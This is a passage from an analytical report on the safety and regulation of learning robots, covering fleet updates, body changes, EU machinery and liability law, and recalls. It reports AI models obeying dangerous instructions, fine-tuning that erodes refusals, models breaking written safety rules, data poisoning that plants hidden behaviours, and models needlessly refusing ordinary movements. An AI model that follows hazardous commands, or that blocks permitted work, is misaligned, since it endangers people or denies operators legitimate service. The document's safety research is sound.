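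HARBOR is a system that designs training for simulated robots. With notes from earlier work, it took 30 minutes instead of four hours to redesign a reward for stacking three cubes. It had already worked on that task, however, so the notes may have contained the answer rather than improved its ability to design rewards. In EndoRSI, a coding agent supervised by people raised an endoscopic robot's success rate from 2 in 21 to 17 in 21 over four versions, tested on a model of the body. This result shows that the robot improved, but not that the agent became better at improving robots.

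The missing comparison is possible, because researchers have run it on software. In HyperAgents, an agent designed rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. Its median score over five runs was 0.372 when it could also revise the part of itself that made revisions, and 0.213 over five runs when that part stayed fixed. In AIDE², another software system, an evolved improver and one designed by people scored almost the same, at 0.780 and 0.782.

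The two reviews disagree partly about definitions. Zhou and colleagues count experience from a physics simulator as physical, while Luo and colleagues want direct evidence from real machines. Zhou and colleagues also exclude changes written by people, whereas Luo and colleagues allow human help as long as the comparison shows where the gain came from. L5 is especially demanding because a system whose updates kept helping by the same amount would not qualify. Despite their differences, both reviews would require a controlled comparison, which PhysEvo and the others lack.

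Running that comparison on real robots would take a lot of robot time. Suppose researchers test two versions of an improver on five new failures, train three robot policies for each combination of version and failure, and give every policy 50 test attempts. That makes 2 × 5 × 3 × 50 = 1,500 attempts. At three minutes each, including resets, the tests would take 75 hours, not counting the practice needed to train the 30 policies.

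## How updates and changes of body affect safety

A safety test shows how one version of the software behaved on one body under the test conditions. An update, a new gripper or a dirty camera can make the result out of date even if the robot still does its job well.

The RoboHarm benchmark illustrates how narrow such a result can be. It tested three models on one type of two-armed robot, using five dangerous instructions that included stabbing a baby doll and heating a can of compressed air. Each instruction had one fixed wording, and each model tried it 20 times. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 20 of its 100 trials and completed the task in 34. GPT-6 Astra refused in 2 and completed 60. The VLA MolmoAct2 refused in none and completed 6, but it has no way to refuse in words, so its few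 completions may reflect a lack of skill.

Fable refused the doll task every time but never refused to heat the can, which it did in 16 of 20 attempts. By the Wilson interval, its true refusal rate for the doll could still be as low as 84%, and the result applies only to that wording and scene. Test conditions also affect the results. According to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, the testing firm Robocurve found that robots exceeded its accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the firm blurred their camera images.

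### A new skill can also be used to do harm

Retraining a robot on harmless tasks can make it more dangerous. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of tasks that need the same movements but differ in whether the robot should do them, such as handing a baby a toy and handing it a knife. The researchers fine-tuned four vision-language-action models on safe demonstrations only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones.

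The researchers repeated the test on a real Franka arm with the VLA π0, using a soft mannequin as the baby and 100 attempts per instruction. They then added recordings in which the robot begins to respond to a hazardous instruction but returns to a safe position.

| Training | Safe tasks completed | Hazardous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Safe demonstrations and refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% |

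The refusal examples removed nearly all the hazardous behaviour without reducing ordinary performance. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs that look alike, such as handing different objects to a baby, so the policy may partly be matching patterns instead of judging danger.

The completion rate also understates the risk. In simulation, π0 without refusal training completed 33% of hazardous tasks but came close to completing 61%. Many of the incomplete tasks failed only because of a poor grasp or a small misalignment, errors that methods such as Recap are designed to remove.

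Refusals are learned behaviour, so later training could erase them through catastrophic forgetting, just as it can erase a grasping skill. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports a loss of this kind in models that process images and text. Chen and colleagues didn't train their refusing policies on further tasks, so their experiment doesn't show how long the refusals would last. A cautious developer would keep refusal examples in the replay buffer and test the robot's refusals after every round of training.

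### Updates that leave the weights alone

A change to the harness can also affect safety. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave four language models five written rules for operating a humanoid. One rule limited the robot to 30% of its top speed when a person was within 1 m, and another required it to stop when a person was within 0.5 m. In each session, a model received 100 scripted commands, along with made-up sensor readings, all as text.

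In half of the sessions, the software kept only the 20 most recent messages and a summary of the rest. This reduced the average number of behavioural problems by 42–57% for all three cloud models. But GPT-4o-mini's outright rule violations nearly doubled, from 3.8 to 7.2 per session, even though the rules remained in its instructions. The change made this model more dangerous in a way that the average did not show.

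These are older models, and the published results come mainly from text. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash committed few or no violations, so a robot's safety can also change when its operator switches to a different language model. Safe models may still be hard to use. Only Gemini consistently slowed the robot to the permitted speed, while other models sometimes refused to move it at all.

### The same movement on a heavier arm

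Suppose the packing firm moves its mug policy to a larger arm. The energy in a collision depends on the arm's speed v and its *effective mass* m, which is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact, including part of the arm and anything it is holding:

E = ½mv².

A robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg has 2 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s, while one with an effective mass of 12 kg has 6. The second arm would have to slow to about 0.58 m/s to have only 2 joules. Energy is only a partial measure of danger, because a sharp tool can injure someone at low energy and a strong gripper can crush a finger while moving slowly.

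A rule can also become less protective on a new body even if its wording stays the same. If the old arm has a top speed of 1 m/s and the new one 2 m/s, a limit of 30% of top speed allows 0.3 m/s on the old arm and 0.6 m/s on the new one. With the masses above, the kinetic energy at the limit rises from 0.18 to 2.16 joules, a factor of 12.

A longer arm can reach people who used to be at a safe distance, and a heavier one may take longer to stop. If the robot reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a, it travels

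d = vt + v²/2a.

An arm moving at 1 m/s that starts braking after a delay of 0.1 seconds stops within 0.2 m if it brakes at 5 m/s², but needs 0.35 m if it brakes at 2 m/s². If the stop depends on a model in the cloud, the delay can affect the stopping distance more than the brakes do. Bajrami and colleagues allowed half a second for a cloud model to respond when the camera disconnected. With that delay, even the arm with better brakes would travel 0.6 m, more than the 0.5 m at which their rules require a stop.

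Stopping safely is harder for a legged robot than for an arm bolted to a table. The arm can usually stay still when its motors lose power, but a humanoid may fall on someone. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a Unitree G1 works beside a conveyor, with a light curtain across the open side of its workspace. The safety controller stops the robot by sending it a message rather than by cutting its power. A safe stop therefore depends on the robot receiving the message and acting on it while keeping its balance.

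Moving from simulation to a real robot can also change a model's decisions. In *LEASH* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined simulated tasks involving people. On a physical robot, models were more cautious, and none of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon ever safely moved a cleaver around a hand or handed someone a small knife. The move made the robot less useful around people, which a simulated test could not have predicted.

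There is still little direct evidence on how safety changes when a skill moves to another body. The tests of π0.7, SkelWAM and KITE measured how well the new robot did its task, but didn't compare contact forces, stopping distances or behaviour around people before and after the move.

### One update on a thousand robots

When robots share a policy, they can all start making the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 robots each do 300 tasks a day and fail at 0.1% of them, for a total of 300 failures a day. If an update raises the failure rate to 1%, the total rises to 3,000 a day.

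In a *staged release*, the operator first installs the update on a small part of the fleet. If the first group were ten robots, the same fault would make them fail about 30 times on the first day instead of the usual 3. The operator could easily notice the increase and stop the release before the other 990 robots had the update.

Rare accidents are much harder to catch this way. If an update creates a probability p of injuring someone on each task, the number of tasks needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury is about

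3/p.

For a risk of 1 in 100,000, that is 300,000 tasks, which would take ten robots 100 days and the full fleet one day. The operator can improve the chance of detecting a fault by counting more frequent warning signs, such as emergency stops and unusually high contact forces. The ten robots should also cover the fleet's different sites, grippers and levels of wear, or the test may miss a fault that affects only some machines.

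Staged release is hard to combine with the fastest forms of fleet learning. Learning While Deploying typically delivers a new policy in under a minute, which leaves no time for a day's trial. An operator could let a small supervised group keep learning at that speed and give the rest of the fleet a fixed version that has passed its tests.

If an update goes wrong, *rollback* restores an earlier version. Rollback works only if the operator restores everything that changed together. Old weights combined with a new action range could make an arm overshoot, and an old policy may not suit a gripper that a technician has since installed. The operator also has to find the cause, because faulty data left in the replay buffer could cause the problem again in the next round of training.

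### False data, unsafe skills and compromised robots

Shared learning also means that an attacker who can add false recordings to the training data may influence robots they have never touched. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a small share of poisoned data can plant a hidden behaviour in a policy that otherwise performs normally. An ordinary success test may therefore miss it, and so may a staged release if nothing triggers the behaviour during the trial.

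A skill package can be dangerous because it may contain code or advice that another robot will follow. A digital signature can confirm who made the package and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is safe. Even an honest seller may have tested it only on a lighter robot, and those tests may not show how it behaves on a heavier one. A buyer can limit the damage by giving each skill only the permissions it needs and first trying it at low speed, away from people.

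A compromised robot can do harm directly, and it may also send false training data to the fleet. The operator can reduce this risk by giving every robot its own credentials, recording where each training example came from, and quarantining data from a suspect machine. No single robot should have the authority to update the others. These measures don't protect against an attacker who controls the central learner, so robots also need limits that a software update can't remove.

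### Limits outside the learned model

Safety limits can be quite simple. A separate controller can cap a robot arm's speed, force and working area whatever the policy outputs, and a protective stop can halt the robot when someone crosses a light curtain. Bajrami and colleagues argue that such fixed rules don't need a language model. Their camera was not certified for safety, so their rules required the robot to stop whenever the camera disconnected, and a separate positioning system could enforce the workspace boundary.

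Fixed limits don't account for what an action means, so a robot could hand a knife to a baby slowly and gently without exceeding any of them. Chen and colleagues added an image-and-text model that could block a VLA's movements. It caught every electrical and fire hazard in their tests but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a valuable object. Averaged over seven kinds of hazard, it caught 77% and wrongly flagged 10% of safe tasks.

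Newer models are better at this kind of supervision. Google says Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's work and calls a VLA to carry it out, can halt a humanoid when a person comes near and let it resume once the area is clear. The table gives Google's test results, as reported in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026).

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting a person within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
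| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Replacing ER 1.6 with ER 2 would therefore be a large safety improvement, so refusing all updates also carries risk. But a score of 93.0% is far too low if the model is the only thing protecting a person from a heavy arm. The score also doesn't separate missed people, which are dangerous, from false alarms, which only slow the work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the stopping feature of an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

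Google DeepMind also released a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, alongside ER 2. Parada explains that it tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. These abilities matter after a change of body because a planner that still uses the old arm's reach or strength limits may attempt something the new arm can't do safely. Utomo notes that the launch announcement gives no scores for the benchmark.

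Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5% in Google DeepMind's tests of resistance to disguised dangerous instructions, up from 82% for ER 2, according to Infobae. Gemini Robotics 2.5 checks its reasoning for hazards while it moves, which increased safe task completion by 43% near people and 33% near obstacles. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how often the robot still acts unsafely.

Several safeguards can catch more than one alone if they fail for different reasons. If two detectors each miss 5% of people independently, both will miss only 0.25%. But detectors that use the same blurred camera may miss the same people, in which case the second adds almost nothing.

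### What to test again after a change

The right tests depend on what changed. The packing firm could use a list like this one:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Refusals and caution around people | Matched safe and hazardous tasks, including old ones |
| New language model or memory settings | Obedience to written rules | Long sessions that trigger each rule |
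| New gripper or tool | Safe grip force and clearance | Contact forces, dropped objects and sharp edges |
| New body | Reach, collision energy and stopping distance | Stops at full speed and load, and all tests of behaviour |
| New skill package | The seller's assumptions about the robot | The skill at low speed with restricted permissions |

Thorough retesting is slow. For each kind of hazard, 381 attempts without a failure would be enough to show that the robot behaves safely more than 99% of the time. At three minutes per attempt, testing five kinds of hazard this way would take about 95 hours for one software version on one body. Simulation can screen out bad updates faster, but the results in *LEASH* are a reason to use the real robot to repeat at least the tests involving people, with a mannequin where someone could get hurt.

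Fixed limits can reduce the testing needed after an update. If a separate controller enforces a robot arm's maximum speed and force, the firm doesn't have to measure them again each time it retrains the policy, as long as the controller and the hardware stay the same. It can then focus its testing on how the policy behaves within those limits. When the firm changes the arm, it has to measure the limits again as well.

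## How law and oversight apply to robots that change

Product safety law developed around machines that were finished when they left the factory. It mostly assumes that a product stays as it was when approved, that one maker is responsible for it, and that an inspector can examine or stop one machine at a time. All three assumptions hold less well for a robot that keeps learning, runs another company's model and shares that model with thousands of other machines.

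### When a changed robot becomes a new product

The main EU law for industrial robots will soon be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, its manufacturer must assess the risks, show that the machine meets a list of safety requirements and attach the CE mark. Manufacturers do this themselves for most machines, but some categories require an independent testing organisation, called a *notified body*. The law doesn't cover machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. It also excludes household appliances that come under EU electrical or radio equipment law, so it might not cover a home robot.

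After the sale, a change requires a new assessment only if it is a *substantial modification*. It must be a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also call for either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Applied to the packing firm's robot, the definition gives these results:

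| Change | Planned by the manufacturer? | More dangerous? | New protection of the listed kinds? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy update described in the original risk assessment | Yes | – | – | No |
| The firm's own retraining to pack plates | No | No | No | No |
| A heavy new tool that needs a light curtain wired into the safety controller | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining that erases the robot's refusal to hand a knife to a child | No | Yes | No | Probably not |

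The last row shows a weakness in the definition. The definition works for hazards that a fence or a stronger frame can control, but a robot's control policy can become more dangerous in ways that no guard would fix.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, except private owners who modify a robot for their own use. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer that fine-tunes robots before delivery could therefore take on those duties more easily than a customer that does so afterwards.

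Manufacturers have an incentive to describe future learning in advance, because a planned change doesn't count as a substantial modification. But according to the regulation's recitals, the original risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates and any intended evolution in the machine's behaviour.

### What a learning machine may change

The Machinery Regulation also limits the learning itself. Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and must be correctable at all times. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. Under these rules, the mug robot could learn a new grasp but couldn't raise its own speed limit near people.

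How much protection this gives depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. "Packing mugs and plates at this station" sets a real boundary, but a general-purpose humanoid's task could naturally be described as "following the user's instructions", which sets hardly any.

A notified body must assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour if they perform a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person comes near. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) advise that, when such a system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system. If a conventional controller enforces the robot's speed and force limits, an independent assessor may never assess the VLA that chooses the robot's movements, however much the VLA learns.

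The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers models that learned during development and then stopped, because their behaviour still comes from learning and can be hard to predict. A narrower reading, which covers only systems that keep changing in use, fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" better, and Intertek sells compliance testing, so it has an interest in the broader one. Under the narrower reading, but not Intertek's, a manufacturer could avoid the compulsory outside assessment by freezing a learned person detector.

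Official guidance hasn't yet settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a group of national and industry experts endorsed four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026, but the chapter on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from its drafters. Officials confirmed in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) that even the finished guide won't be binding. The minutes also record concern that existing technical standards only partly cover the new AI requirements. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but products affected by the new AI requirements may need a supplementary certificate.

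### The AI Act before and after the Digital Omnibus

*Article 43* of the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system, even if the same customer goes on using it. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the original approval. Under *Recital 128*, a new operating system, software architecture or intended purpose can make the system a new one, but learning within the assessed plan does not.

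Under Article 15 of the Act, developers of systems that keep learning must also eliminate or reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence a system's later inputs. A robot has this kind of problem if it trains on failed attempts that its own success detector counted as successes.

These rules were originally going to apply to many robots alongside the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed that by moving machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. In principle, a machine manufacturer then won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The new timetable is:

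| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 9 December 2026 | New EU product liability rules begin to cover newly marketed products |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in other regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

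For about 18 months, robots may come under the Machinery Regulation without the added AI requirements. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, human oversight, robustness, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Because the robustness rules cover feedback loops, the added requirements must cover them too.

Article 43 isn't on the list of provisions that the Commission must reflect. Unless the Commission goes further, a robot covered by machinery law will need a new assessment only if a change meets that law's narrower definition of substantial modification. The AI Act's broader test, based on whether a change may affect compliance, would have been more likely to require a new assessment after retraining that erased a robot's refusals.

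Some products, including medical robots, remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Omnibus gives their makers an incentive not to change old designs. If one unit of a model is lawfully on the market before the rules apply, the maker can keep selling that model without meeting them until it makes a significant design change. The exemption ends even if the change makes the robot safer.

### Approving a plan for future changes

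US medical-device law has a more developed procedure for approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the approved plan can release those changes without a new application.

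A similar plan for the mug robot might allow retraining on new shapes of mug, provided the arm, gripper, speed and force limits stayed the same. It would set the tests in advance, including a minimum success rate and a check that the robot still refuses hazardous instructions. An update that failed any test would not be released. Switching to a suction gripper or handling hot drinks would fall outside the plan and need separate approval.

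The EU also lets manufacturers plan for change, but a machine's manufacturer often assesses its own plan. The FDA reviews a plan before anyone relies on it, which gives the public a stronger check. That review works best when the manufacturer can predict what the system will learn, because a plan to "improve at household tasks" would give an assessor little to test.

Vehicle rules also require approval of the update process. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer needs a certified software update management system. The manufacturer must identify the software on each vehicle type, check whether an update affects the vehicle's approval, and tell the user about the update. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Changes that affect the approval go back to the approval authority. The closest option in the Machinery Regulation is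 *full quality assurance*, in which a notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality system, but most robots won't need it.

Qin and colleagues argue that their identity hash, which stays the same when a skill's version changes, could save a robot from being recertified after every update. By contrast, Uptane, an update system for cars, signs new identifying information for each update.

A stable hash makes it easier to follow one agent's history, but it can't show that the original safety assessment still holds. Under EU law, whether it does depends on how the change affects the risks.

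### How product liability treats learning and updates

Safety approval doesn't determine who compensates someone the robot injures. In the EU, that will often depend on the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states have to write into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification can bring them under the new ones.

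The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine, by download or through the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It can't use that defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The ability to supply updates can count as control. A robot maker that maintains a fleet's policy therefore can't easily avoid liability by pointing out that a robot learned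 the dangerous movement after delivery.

A substantial modification can also restart the ten-year period after which claims normally expire. According to the directive's recitals, continued learning could cause such a modification, but it may be hard to tell on which day thousands of small updates together became substantial.

### One injury, several possible defendants

Suppose in March 2027 a worker at the packing firm reaches into a box to straighten a mug, and the robot's arm comes down without slowing and breaks two of the worker's fingers. One company supplied the VLA. A second built the robot and distributes its updates. A small software company wrote the mug-packing skill, and the packing firm operates the robot. All the products are new enough for the directive to apply.

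| What investigators find | Who would probably answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A VLA update became worse at recognising gloved hands, and the robot maker installed it | Model supplier and robot maker | The maker integrated a defective component |
| The robot learned a faster, riskier approach through practice | Robot maker | It supplied a robot that could learn and kept control of its updates |
| The skill used a grip force unsuitable for this robot | Skill author, and the robot maker if it approved the skill | The skill is software, and approval can bring it within the maker's control |
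| The packing firm fitted a heavy tool that needed new guards | Packing firm, possibly as a manufacturer | It substantially modified the robot outside the maker's control |
| The packing firm switched off the light curtain | Packing firm, under national law on employers | The robot itself may not have been defective |

If several companies are liable for a worker's injury, the worker can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. A robot maker can agree by contract not to recover its payment from a small software company, which could protect small companies that write robot skills from claims that would ruin them.

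The model supplier has a defence if the defect came from the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions. Suppose the supplier approved its VLA model only for light arms, and the robot maker connected it to a much heavier one. Predictions that were safe on a light arm might break fingers on the heavier one, but the defect could lie in the robot maker's decision to use the model with that arm. The supplier would have a weaker case if it had advertised the model as suitable for any robot body.

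Responsibility is less clear when the operator connects a general-purpose language model through the robot's programming interface. According to the directive's recitals, a robot maker doesn't consent to an outside component just by making the connection possible. The packing firm might then have to look to the model supplier, its own contracts and national negligence law. The robot maker would face more liability for an official integration that it supplies and updates.

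Jena and colleagues list the origin of skills and their safety verification among the unsolved problems of skill shops. Without a reliable record of who wrote and changed a skill package, the worker might not know whom to sue.

The directive makes it easier for an injured person to prove a claim. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant records. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules make missing version records a risk for the companies as well as for the worker. The directive does not cover all of the packing firm's losses, because it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes.

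### Recording which model ran on which body

To find out why the arm failed to slow, an investigator would need to know which policy was running at that moment. A serial number identifies only the body. Two robots with consecutive numbers may have different policies, and one robot may have run several in the same week.

A useful record would identify the robot and list its tools, calibration, policy version, language model version, action range and skill packages, along with when each combination was active. If a cloud supplier can replace a model without changing anything on the robot, the supplier also needs to keep part of this record.

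The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of software changes. A log of safety software versions must be available for five years after each upload. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, its control system must also be designed so that data on how its safety software makes decisions can be recorded and remains available for one year.

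These periods can be too short for civil claims. Under the liability directive, an injured person usually has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company, so the data on the robot's decision could be gone before the case begins. The regulation also provides for these logs exclusively to demonstrate compliance to an authority, so parties may dispute their use in court. A packing policy with no safety function might not appear in the safety software log.

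Authorities can ask for source code or programming logic when they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as software in a form that people can understand, and a learned policy's weights don't fit that definition well. An authority might receive the program that loads the policy but still need the weights, the training records and a matching robot to reproduce an accident.

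### Registering bodies and agents

Finding every affected robot is a separate problem. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to mark each machine with identifying information. For ten years, manufacturers, importers and distributors must also be able to name the businesses that supplied them and the businesses they supplied. But that duty covers only these companies, so it may not be possible to trace a robot to the firm or family using it.

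US drone rules offer one model for a fuller register. Owners generally have to register drones that weigh more than 250 grams, and most registered drones must broadcast identifying information in flight. A similar register could help authorities contact the owners of heavy mobile robots. But authorities could learn little from it about a robot's behaviour, because the registration number stays with the body when an agent moves to another one. They would also need a linked record of the agents and models authorised to control each body.

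Such records would also reveal a lot about people's homes and workplaces. A register could limit this by holding only the robot's serial number, its owner's contact details and the name of the company that keeps the software history. Authorities could then request the detailed log after an accident, without constant access to every robot's activities.

The EU's planned *digital product passport*, a set of product records that people open through a QR code, could hold some of this information. The European Commission told its machinery experts that the passport could in theory include technical files, with different levels of access for different users. But authorities would get access only if the law for that type of product granted it. The passport also only stores information, so it couldn't stop a faulty robot.

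### Recalling a model from many machines

The Machinery Regulation defines a *recall* as getting a product back from its user. A recall suits a cracked arm, but a faulty policy may need only a software update. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine presents a risk, the manufacturer must also inform the national authorities.

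Companies already fix recalled vehicles by updating their software. In November 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision, because one had struck a pedestrian and then dragged her while trying to pull over. The next month Tesla recalled about two million US vehicles to change its Autopilot driver-assistance system, mostly through wireless updates. In each case, a single company was responsible for the vehicles and could update them.

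A VLA shared by several robot makers would be harder to recall. Suppose its supplier discovers that version 7 fails to recognise gloved hands. The supplier may know which companies licensed it but not which robots run it. Each robot maker has duties for its own machines, but the supplier may have none under the Machinery Regulation unless it sells the VLA separately as a safety component.

A recall across these bodies would involve several steps:

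1. The supplier identifies the affected versions, including copies that customers have fine-tuned.
2. Each robot maker finds the machines that use them.
3. The makers decide what each machine can safely do in the meantime. A slow arm behind a fence might keep working, while a humanoid among people might have to stop.
4. Each maker tests the correction on its own bodies before releasing it.
5. The makers confirm that the robots installed the correction, including robots that were offline when it came out.

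Recalls are most likely to miss fine-tuned copies. A customer may have changed every weight and renamed the policy without removing the fault. A recall notice that lists only the original file would miss that copy, so the records need to show which model each copy came from. They also need to trace skills this way, because other robots may have rewritten a faulty skill for their own hardware.

In an emergency, someone may have to revoke an agent's access before a fix is ready. The cloud supplier can stop answering the agent's requests, and the owner can cancel its passwords for robots, doors and accounts. Neither step stops a copy running on the robot's own computer, so the robot's controller also has to reject commands from that copy. Under the Machinery Regulation, losing a network connection must not create a hazard, so cutting off a cloud model should leave the robot in a safe condition.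 A humanoid on a staircase, for example, may need to finish its step.

Operators should decide in advance who can stop a whole fleet. A robot maker may need to stop a dangerous fleet at once, but a stolen revocation key would let an attacker shut down every robot that accepts it. Requiring two organisations to approve a fleet-wide stop would make misuse harder but would add some delay. A local emergency stop shouldn't need anyone's approval.

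### Humanoids under US and Chinese rules

Humanoids in US workplaces are largely covered by rules written for machines in general. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration can enforce machine-guarding requirements and employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The industrial robot standard ANSI/A3 R15.06, revised in 2025, adopts the international standard ISO 10218. Such standards are generally voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires them. They suit fixed arms better than robots that have to keep their balance. The International Organization for Standardization has been developing a separate standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1.

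China has put more emphasis on coordinated standards for the humanoid industry. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up a committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI in 2025. A framework followed in early 2026, with planned standards for components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics, but it isn't a safety approval. Shanghai industry groups had published voluntary governance guidelines in 2024 that called for risk warnings and emergency response systems. Common standards could make it easier to test many manufacturers' bodies in the same way, but a standard for the body won't by itself establish who must retest it after a policy update.

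### Freeze the model, limit its changes or monitor it

One option is to approve a model and then keep it frozen. People would encounter the version that was tested, and an investigator could reproduce its behaviour after an accident. For a robot that works near children or patients, this predictability may justify some loss of performance. The main objection is that freezing also preserves faults. A rule that made it slow or expensive to replace Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 with ER 2, which is much better at detecting people, could leave those children or patients with the more dangerous robot. The robot's body also wears out, so even with a frozen model it may not behave as it did in the test.

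Pre-approved limits would let developers make improvements within a tested range. The packing firm could retrain its robot on new mugs every week but would need another review for a new gripper or a higher speed. This approach fits existing law best, since EU rules already distinguish planned from unplanned changes and the FDA has a procedure for reviewing plans for future changes. However, it depends on describing the danger in advance. Speed and force are easy to limit, whereas a rule against "unsafe requests" has to cover situations that nobody has listed. The plan also has to be narrow enough for approval to be meaningful, but broad enough that the manufacturer doesn't need a new review for every useful change.

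Continuous monitoring could reveal hazards that neither the developer nor the assessor predicted. It would be especially useful if companies pooled their reports, because a fault too rare for any one firm to recognise could soon show up in the combined data. Monitoring can't replace testing before release, however, because the injury count rises only after people get hurt.

Accident records would also need to become more detailed. The European Commission's study of machinery accidents left out a European database of injuries outside work because the data were incompatible. Industry representatives asked for investigations to establish whether the machine was at fault. For a learning robot, investigators would also need to know which policy, skill and body were in use. Otherwise, a fault in one model shared by several robots could look like unrelated accidents with different machines.

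A reasonable arrangement would use all three approaches for different parts of the robot. The firm could freeze the controller that enforces speed and force limits, let the packing policy learn within a reviewed plan, and monitor near misses as well as injuries. A change of body would require a new review, since the old limits may no longer protect people. Small manufacturers and skill authors would struggle most, since they may have too few robots to run the tests or notice a rare fault. Shared test centres and accident reporting could help them, provided that companies didn't have to reveal their models to competitors.
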